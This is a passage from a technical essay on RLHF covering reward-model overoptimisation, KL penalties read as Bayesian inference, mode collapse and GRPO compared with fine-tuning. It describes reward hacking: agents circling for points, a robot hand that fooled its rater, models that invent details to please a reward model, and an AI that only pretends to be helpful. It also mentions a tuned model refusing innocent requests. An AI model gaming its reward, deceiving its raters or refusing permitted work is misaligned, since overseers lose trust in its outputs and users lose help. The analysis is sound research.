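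Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly later losses reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so doubling β halves both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

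Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several shapes, and a curve chosen that way may fit only the data at hand. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they checked them up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that these trends may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do.

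Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error could make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the gain in proxy score would come from noise, but quality would never fall. With three times as much variance in quality as in noise, for example, each extra point of proxy score would still bring 0.75 points of quality. Since such noise can't explain a falling gold score, they mainly attributed the fall to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy may have learned from short answers that longer is better, and it will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

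This supports Karpathy's second reason with measurements rather than an anecdote. The experiment can't test his first reason, because it defines the gold score as the true reward. With real labellers, what people choose also differs from what they want, and Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this difference.

The same problem appears in best-of-n sampling, which never updates the language model, so it isn't unique to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked much alike, though RL's peaked higher. DPO, which has no separate reward model, degrades in a similar way, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

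### Measurements from 2026

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, asked how much of the gain in proxy score is real. They trained Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters against reward models built from the same two families. They used RLHF proper, with a policy-gradient algorithm and a KL penalty. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. The proxy reward models learned from a common pool of comparisons and predicted held-out choices equally well, with about 80% accuracy.

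By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off but barely fell. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so almost none of the later gain in proxy score reflected real improvement. Wang and colleagues attribute the gold score's stability to the KL penalty. It fell further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

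They also asked the models a set of ordinary factual questions and a set about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Language model | Reward model | Gain without counterpart in gold score | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | – | 21% | 95% |
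| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could tell true statements from false ones. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the models trained on it almost always invented some. They had done so most of the time before RL too, so training added little. Models trained on the Llama reward model explained how to look up the answer instead of giving one, and the share of factual questions that the Llama model answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%. Two reward models of equal accuracy can therefore push a language model towards opposite faults, which their accuracy doesn't reveal.

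Wang and colleagues found some evidence of the same process in published models. In three model series from the Allen Institute for AI, headings, lists and similar formatting became more common during preference tuning with DPO. They then stayed level during the final RLVR stage, which checks only whether the answer is right and so does not reward formatting.

In creative writing, a judge's accuracy was an even poorer guide to how well it would train a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing before picking the better of two stories with judges that pick at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that picked at once trained better writing models in seven of eight matched settings. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writing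 model's gold rating rose to 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, and then fell to 501. With an untrained judge of the same kind, it finished at 542. The writing models learned by online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh pairs of answers, so the result concerns learned preferences but not PPO. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

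Karpathy's estimate of a few hundred steps still looks reasonable for some setups. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from numerical scores failed within 200 steps of RL. Each update with new scores repaired it, but the language model overoptimised again within another 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert model's written comments was considerably more robust.

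All of these experiments use a model as the final measure of quality, so they share the main limitation of the 2022 study. They also show that whether quality falls or merely stops improving depends on the penalty, the reward model and the length of training.

### Classical agents with learned and faulty rewards

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the one Karpathy imagined. They trained agents to play games using human comparisons of the agents' behavior. The agents never saw the games' scores, but the researchers did, so they could check the learned reward against a true one. To separate the effect of human error, they also ran tests in which the comparisons came from the true score instead of from people.

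| Task | Comparisons | Result, relative to training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700, from people | Nearly as good |
| The same robot tasks | 1,400, generated | Slightly better |
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300, generated | As good or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Up to 5,500, generated | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Up to 5,500, generated | Never as good, though much improved |
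| Enduro | 5,500, from people | Better |

Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward sometimes worked better than the true one because it gave credit earlier. In the racing game Enduro, a random player hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true score gives the agent little to learn from, while labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. On Qbert, the agent trained on people's comparisons did not get past the first level, possibly because the short clips are confusing to judge. The results with human labels come from single runs, so small differences mean little. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function.

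These were classical agents, and reinforcement learning worked on them with a learned reward. But the learned reward also failed in the way Karpathy describes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. The standard RLHF recipe finishes the reward model before policy optimisation begins, so it lacks this safeguard unless developers repeat the whole cycle.

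People can also be fooled, even when the agent is a robot. Gao and colleagues recall a robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to satisfy the person watching.

A reward that isn't learned can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping. The points for targets were meant to guide the boat around the course, but they made driving in circles the best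 policy.

A poor proxy reward is not a good reason to call RLHF barely reinforcement learning, because the boat's reward was a poor proxy too, and hardly anybody would say the same of its training. If the reward defines the task, as textbooks conventionally assume, the boat solved its task, and so does a language model that writes "the the the" for a high score. Whoever chose the reward made the mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLHF is "not just supervised fine-tuning with a different loss". The policy samples its own answers and learns from their scores, which is why the textbook treats reward hacking as a central concern.

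*Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, supports this with a general theorem. It examines when a proxy is safe to optimise, meaning that no policy change that raises the proxy reward lowers the true one. If every possible randomised policy is allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently meet this condition only when one of them is constant, and so useless for training. The result applies to reinforcement learning in general, including robots and mazes.

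Karpathy's contrast with Go does retain some force, because a learned reward contains only a limited amount of information. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the average gain in true quality:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The proof uses a simplified model, but the bound holds however the reward model is fitted. When p = 1, raising M from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the results closely fitted the predicted square-root-of-a-logarithm curve. These experiments used best-of-n and direct reweighting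 of the answers, without policy-gradient training.

AlphaGo faced no such ceiling, because the rules of Go determined the correct winner of every new game it played. A model in RLVR is in nearly the same position when a program can check each new solution. In RLHF, generating more answers provides no new information about what people like unless somebody judges some of them. The 2017 Atari agents were limited in the same way once their labellers stopped work, so the difference is between learned rewards and given ones, and classical agents have been trained on both.

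## What the penalty for leaving the original model changes

Wang and colleagues found that answer quality levelled off under RLHF instead of collapsing, and they credited the KL penalty. On their account, the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text that the reward model can judge. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty changes the problem itself, from maximising reward to Bayesian inference, which means updating a probability distribution to fit new evidence. If they are right, it is somewhat forced to describe the objective of RLHF as reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns the policy-optimisation step and takes the reward model as given.

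### Distribution collapse

A robot that maximizes average reward may always take the same shortest path to its charger, and it loses nothing by doing so. The same objective has a less desirable result in a language model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The average reward reaches its maximum of 2 only if the model always gives the third answer. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome *distribution collapse*. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the best policy can spread its probability over them, but it gives every other answer a probability of zero.

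Korbak's example comes from a model that Khalifa and colleagues tuned in 2021. A text earned a reward of 1 if it contained the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise, so repeating the word earned nothing extra. Although infinitely many sentences contain "Paris", the tuned model produced a narrow range of texts that mentioned it as often as possible.

The example differs a little from the theory because every text containing "Paris" scores 1, so a model that wrote varied sentences about the city would also have been optimal. The objective allowed the collapse but didn't require it, so something in the training process must also have contributed. Korbak and colleagues list similar losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

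They argue that collapse is a separate problem from a flawed reward. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training could try every possible text, the optimal policy would still give only one answer. They concede that one might want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but reply that a model with a full distribution can also express how uncertain it is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

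### The best policy under the penalty

The penalty changes which policy is best, and the result takes only a few lines to derive. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$. The objective of RLHF is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now take as a target the reweighted distribution from the earlier example of the overrated answer, with the penalty's weight written as β:

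$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

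The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Unlike the penalty, the divergence in this last line measures distance from $\pi^*$ rather than from the original model.

Suppose the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are again 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3*e* and 0.1*e*², or 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

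| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 |

At β = 1, always giving the third answer would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a total of −0.30. Keeping the reference model unchanged would earn 0.50, and the best policy earns log 2.15, or about 0.77. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving the third answer is only 0.23, much less than the reward gained, so the best policy collapses almost completely onto that answer. The penalty therefore prevents collapse only if it is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

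### Why this is inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for $\pi^*$ has that form, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

The likelihood has to be the probability of some event. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds it inoffensive. Then $e^r$ is that probability, and with β = 1 the target $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reader finding the text inoffensive. Such rewards can't be positive, but if a finite example has positive scores, we can subtract a constant from every score to make them all zero or negative without changing $\pi^*$.

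The Bayesian interpretation is looser for an ordinary reward model, whose scores aren't the log-probability of any event that somebody observed. Developers also choose the value of β. Setting it to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times, since $e^{r/0.1}$ is $e^r$ raised to the tenth power, and doing this with real data would be a statistical mistake.

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible because $Z$ is a sum over all possible texts. *Variational inference* is a standard way to avoid such sums by searching a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. In RLHF, the family consists of the distributions that the network can represent, and the last equation above shows that raising the penalised reward brings the network closer to $\pi^*$. Dividing that equation by β also shows that $J/\beta$ cannot exceed $\log Z$, which statisticians call the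 log evidence. Korbak and colleagues therefore identify the RLHF objective with the *evidence lower bound*, the quantity that variational inference maximises.

For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Suppose developers want a chatbot that never curses but otherwise talks as before. The target is the original model's outputs with all those that contain curses removed. Training can approximate this target, and so can a program that samples from the original model and discards any answer that contains a curse. If the chatbot behaves badly, the developers can ask whether they specified the wrong target or failed to reach the right one.

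Korbak and colleagues also use the reading of RLHF as inference to argue that RL is the wrong framework. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, and that minimising a divergence works without RL. Their example is Generative Distributional Control, which gets comparable results using the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This version averages over texts from the target distribution instead of texts from the model, so it can't be rewritten as an expected reward. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. One can still fold the penalty into the reward, but the reward then depends on the policy's own probabilities, and nothing in RL explains why anyone would choose such a reward.

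The first half of that argument is weaker than the second. Gao and colleagues mostly ran PPO without a KL penalty in their overoptimisation experiments, and the answers still improved at first. Developers can therefore stop such training while the model is better than it was before training.

### The same equation for robots

Many classical agents also have the inference form, so it does not separate RLHF from reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues say their perspective comes from *control as inference*, a general framework they credit to a 2018 paper by Levine. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for whole trajectories and describes it as a known result in that literature, mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference.

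Designers of classical agents often add an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for choosing actions more randomly. When the set of actions is fixed, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every action the same probability. The robot on the nine-square floor has six shortest paths. If it maximises reward alone, it may settle on any one of them. With a modest entropy bonus, its best policy uses all six equally often, and the probabilities of its routes follow the same exponential formula as those of the language model's answers.

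So anyone who reclassifies RLHF as inference because of this equation has to reclassify the robot's training too. Korbak and colleagues answer that control as inference need not be formulated as equivalent to RL, and that some versions treat the agent as a model that generates behaviour instead of a rule for picking the best action. That may be a good reason to prefer the inference vocabulary in general, but it doesn't show that RLHF differs in kind from training robots.

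The equivalence works more smoothly for text than for many classical problems. Korbak points out in *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his posts and comments, that a simple version of Levine's derivation has an optimism bias. Suppose a robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 point and a slippery one worth 3 points a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, or 0.3 on average. Weighting each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$ with β = 0.5 gives the safe route a weight of 7.4 and the slippery one about 41, because the formula treats lucky outcomes as if the robot could choose them. The rest of Levine's paper deals with this problem. It doesn't arise in standard RLHF, where chance doesn't affect what follows from the model's choices.

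Exploration is another difficulty. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* shows that the popular "RL as inference" approximation can do badly on very simple problems, because an agent has to consider what it will learn from its actions as well as the reward they will bring. A small modification fixes this. The problem seems less serious for RLHF, since the reward model can score any answer, although the model being trained still has to produce good answers before training can reinforce them.

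RLHF differs from the robot's entropy bonus in its reference policy, a pretrained language model containing a great deal of information that a uniform reference lacks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an entropy bonus in RLHF with no reference model. The bonus failed to prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores for bad answers, while the ordinary KL penalty did better. This is probably because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, and a uniform reference assigns "the the the the" the same probability as any sentence of the same length. This evidence suggests that RLHF depends heavily on the pretrained model as a prior, which supports the Bayesian argument's emphasis on the prior more than its conclusion about the name.

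### What Christiano and Hilton objected to

Korbak also posted the argument on an online forum, where Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, agreed that separating the target from the method was valuable. He disagreed about collapse. He thought a model should often converge to a policy with no randomness, because it should give the output that looks best. If someone wants ten different samples, he argued, the reward should include diversity, and staying close to web text is a crude way to get it. He valued the penalty because it keeps the model exploring and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to keep up.

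Another commenter took the opposite view of the penalty. Christiano seemed to expect that people could eventually give good feedback even on complex tasks such as telling the truth. Someone who doubts this needs protection against optimising bad feedback, and staying close to existing data provides some. Korbak replied similarly that web text may already roughly match what people want, so a reward model would only have to be right about texts like those. Korbak also argued that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

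Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the overoptimisation study, thought the theory mattered less in practice. As long as training changed the model only a little, he expected any method to work if it raised reward and controlled the change. He thought well-tuned PPO could work without the KL penalty, because PPO already limits each update. Korbak replied that clipping in PPO and early stopping are implicit KL penalties, so they too can be seen as updating a prior.

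The two positions are closer than they look. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes how PPO clips the ratio between the new and the old policy's probabilities, and how its predecessor, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), enforced a limit on the divergence. Both methods measure the change from the policy before the update, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures it from a frozen model. Limits on single steps add up. In an idealised version, each update multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{r/\eta}$, where a large η means a small step. After $k$ updates the policy is

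$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{kr(y)/\eta}$$

which is the penalised optimum with β = η/k. With η = 10, ten updates produce the β = 1 row of the table above and a hundred produce the β = 0.1 row. Stopping early therefore does the job of a penalty, as Korbak said, but if nobody stops the run, the policy goes on to collapse. Real PPO updates only roughly resemble this scheme.

Another commenter asked why collapse would be bad if the model collapsed onto an answer that was really the best, and whether the argument would still hold once a model searches the web or talks to somebody. Korbak thought this reflected a philosophical difference between wanting a decision-maker and wanting a model of a distribution over texts. He granted that a single best action in each state is arguably what one wants from a decision-maker. The title of the 2022 paper is therefore partly a claim about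 what language models are for, which the mathematics can't settle.

### How much protection the penalty gives

Both sides of the exchange treated the penalty as some protection against a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper on RLHF, shows that this protection depends on how rare very large errors in the reward are. If they are rare enough, which statisticians call a light tail, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward while their answers are no better than the original model's.

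A large enough error in the reward model can always outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 0.15. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.015, while the average reward rises by about 10. The penalty stays small because the divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more probable the answer becomes.

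The Bayesian reading is consistent with this case, since evidence of unlimited strength can override a prior, but it doesn't predict it. Korbak and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the weaknesses of reward models. They also say it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β and does not yet explain the observation that reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

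### Training without the penalty

Developers treat β as a setting they can adjust. According to Lambert's course slides, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the model drifted too far from the reference model and lowered it when the model stayed too close. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same distance from the reference model. In Bayesian terms, the controller kept changing the strength of the evidence so that the posterior would end up at a distance from the prior chosen in advance.

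Training of reasoning models has moved further from the 2022 formula. Lambert reports that developers often dropped the penalty and used other forms of regularisation. His slides show a run that applied GRPO directly to OLMo-2-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, with β set to 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control, a pattern he calls healthy. The run used RLVR, so its reward did not come from a learned model, whose errors make drift dangerous in RLHF.

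Most open frontier pipelines, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, still include a KL-style penalty or an equivalent term for each token, according to *Preliminary investigation KL penalties in RL can increase*, a forum post that includes tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The post adds that the details of proprietary training aren't public. It and Lambert's slides may be describing different stages or different models, and together they support only the conclusion that the penalty is now optional.

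This limits the scope of the Bayesian argument. With β = 0 the objective is only expected reward, which Korbak and colleagues would agree is reinforcement learning. Training the same model with the same algorithm and data would then count as inference at β = 0.001 and as RL at β = 0, although a β that small hardly affects the outcome when rewards are 0 or 1. It makes more sense to treat the difference as a matter of degree that depends on the strength of the penalty. RLHF with a strong penalty behaves much like a modest update of the original model, while training with a weak penalty, or with no penalty and no early stopping, differs little from ordinary reward maximisation.

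### RLHF as conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors consider pretrained models as predictors of text, or of whatever else a camera or other sensor might record. Conditioning such a model means asking what it would predict given that some observation holds, which a prompt does directly. Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is that RLHF does this indirectly, so the trained model is still a predictor, now conditioned on text that satisfies the reward, rather than some sort of agent.

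For some rewards the condition is easy to state. If a model that predicts camera images gets a reward of 1 when a cat is in the frame and 0 otherwise, maximising the reward is equivalent to conditioning on a cat being in the frame. The condition is much less clear when the reward is for beautiful images, because the model could predict a more beautiful world or images that flatter a particular rater's taste. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness could lead to text by a helpful AI or by an AI that pretends to be helpful, and the scores alone would not distinguish them. Hubinger and his co-authors suggest using the logarithm of a human probability estimate as the reward, because rewards act as log-probabilities in the Bayesian formula. At a minimum, they suggest using a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

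*Conditioning Predictive Models* says that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, an RLHF run with a KL penalty would make the hypothesis true. That seems too quick, because any policy that gives every text some probability is the penalised optimum for the reward $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, even a policy that lies whenever lying helps it towards a goal. The formula determines how probable each answer is on the training prompts, but not what computation inside the network produces those probabilities or how the network will behave on prompts unlike those in training. The hypothesis is about generalisation, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* says elsewhere, so it needs separate evidence.

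They also don't believe that the formal result carries over to implicit penalties, such as early stopping or PPO's limit on each step. But they suspect that the difference may not matter much, because Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty brought more proxy reward at a given distance from the original model but no more true reward. The evidence they find hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis is *mode collapse*, the tendency of RL-tuned models to get stuck on one kind of high-reward output. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse even innocent requests. A conditioned predictor should instead keep producing varied outputs when several meet the condition equally well.

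### Diversity after RLHF

The formula for the optimum gives a precise prediction about variety. For any two answers A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

If two answers earn equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. A penalised model asked to mention Paris should therefore write about the city in as many ways as the original did, but no more. *KL collapse*, a technical write-up, stresses this limit for RLVR, where all correct answers score 1. If the reference model finds one valid proof a hundred times as often as another, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever β is. With β = 0.1, the rarer proof would need an extra reward of 0.46 to become equally likely. *KL collapse* concludes that reversing the direction of the KL divergence can't fix the problem, because a flexible enough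 network would reach the same target either way.

A small β magnifies even slight differences in reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. At β = 1 the best policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. At β = 0.1 it gives A 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this *preference collapse*, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's answers, and attributes it to the KL penalty. The paper proposes a different regulariser, based on the negative logarithm of the policy's own probabilities, which provably reproduces the reward model's preference shares. That regulariser removes the reference model from the penalty, and the failure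 of the plain entropy bonus suggests that this could cause problems.

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving diversity, but according to the 2024 paper it destroys diversity. Both use the same formula, but they compare the penalised policy with different things. The policy is more varied than one that only maximises reward, but it can still be far less varied than the people whose preferences it learned.

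Early observations of real models were confusing. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a widely read post from the research company Conjecture, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave strikingly uniform answers to prompts such as requests for a random number. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF, but its author later learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then informally compared models on similar prompts, including requests for a random integer, and found no special effect of RLHF.

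*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* compared entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. A comment under it disputed this measure. A model could have many likely next words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party, an example from Christiano that the comment mentions. The variety that matters in this example is among whole answers, and it can fall without lowering the entropy of single tokens.

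Kirk and colleagues compared the stages of training more systematically in 2023 and found that RLHF produced substantially less diverse outputs than supervised fine-tuning, although the RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs. This result for RLHF itself counts against any simple claim that the penalty preserves the original model's range. It doesn't refute the formula, because a model may lose variety either because β was small and the target itself was narrow, or because training never reached a broader target. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare the trained model with the penalised optimum for its own reward model, for example by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$.

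## Whether the training update differs from supervised learning

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning as two different kinds of training, but on paper their updates look almost the same. SFT takes an answer $y$ that somebody has written for the prompt $x$ and changes the model's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad y \text{ from a dataset}$$

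A policy gradient that treats the whole answer as one action uses

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad y \text{ sampled from } \pi_\theta$$

The gradient is the same in both lines, but the source and weight of the answer differ. In SFT, a person or another model writes the answer, and every answer has a weight of 1. In the policy gradient, the model being trained writes the answer, and the weight Ψ depends on how well the answer scored. If Ψ is negative, the update makes the answer less likely.

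Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third is right. If training could adjust the three answers' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities) directly, a supervised fine-tuning step on the third answer would raise its logit by 0.9 units and lower the others by 0.6 and 0.3. A policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest makes the same change when the model samples the third answer, and no change otherwise. The model samples that answer one time in ten, so the average policy-gradient update has the same direction as the supervised update but is a tenth as large.

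A reward of 10 for the third answer would make the averages equal. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reward to present SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. If the model produces the written answer, the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer. Otherwise, it is 0. The reward is odd because it depends on the policy itself, growing as the answer becomes less likely. The survey also describes a method by Wu and colleagues that removes the extra weight on unlikely answers by multiplying each token's SFT loss by the token's probability.

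### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Conversely, Samineni and colleagues reduce reinforcement learning to fine-tuning. They start from GRPO, which samples a group of answers and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers to 17 × 24 are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

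The full GRPO objective also has a KL penalty and clips probability ratios as PPO does. The clipping matters only when a program makes several updates from one batch of answers. Samineni and colleagues drop the penalty, citing reports that it has little effect on performance when clipping already limits each update. They also assume that every probability ratio stays within the permitted range, so they can ignore the clipping. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so they can move the advantage outside the sum over tokens.

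Because the automatic check gives only 1 or 0, all correct answers to a prompt now share one advantage, $A^+$, and all wrong ones share another, $A^-$. For the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, the result is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A^{+}\sum_{\text{correct } y}\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;A^{-}\sum_{\text{wrong } y}\frac{1}{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

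where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The first sum is SFT on the model's own correct answers. Researchers had already trained models by repeating that procedure: sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones, fine-tuning on the rest and sampling again. Samineni and colleagues call it filtered iterative fine-tuning. The second sum does the reverse for wrong answers, which ordinary SFT has no counterpart for.

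Despite the derivation, the two methods still weight answers differently. Samineni and colleagues' version of filtered fine-tuning gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, whereas GRPO in the example above gives a correct answer three times the weight of a wrong one. To test whether this difference matters, they trained models with both methods. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

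| Test and model | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | 91.5 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 78.24 | 76.37 | 74.98 |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 71.43 | 65.89 | 53.57 |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 37.73 | 37.86 | 44.01 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.00 | 49.40 | 48.60 |

Samineni and colleagues call the results "comparable", which is fair for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B solved 65% of the problems before training and 91.8% after training with PPO, whose value estimates gave it no advantage over either simpler method. With about 1,000 test problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points.

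In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 5.5 points higher than fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers, a larger gap than chance would explain in a test set of that size. It scored almost 18 points higher than fine-tuning on correct answers alone, the only version that most people would recognise as supervised learning. With the smaller model, the order was reversed. On MATH-500, a test of harder problems, the Llama model solved 40.8% before training. It did worse after GRPO training on GSM8K, while the fine-tuned versions improved. Since neither method was always ahead, these results suggest that the two are related but not interchangeable.

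Training that only made wrong answers less likely also had uneven effects across tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 76% on GSM8K, about the same as with the other methods, but scored zero on Countdown.

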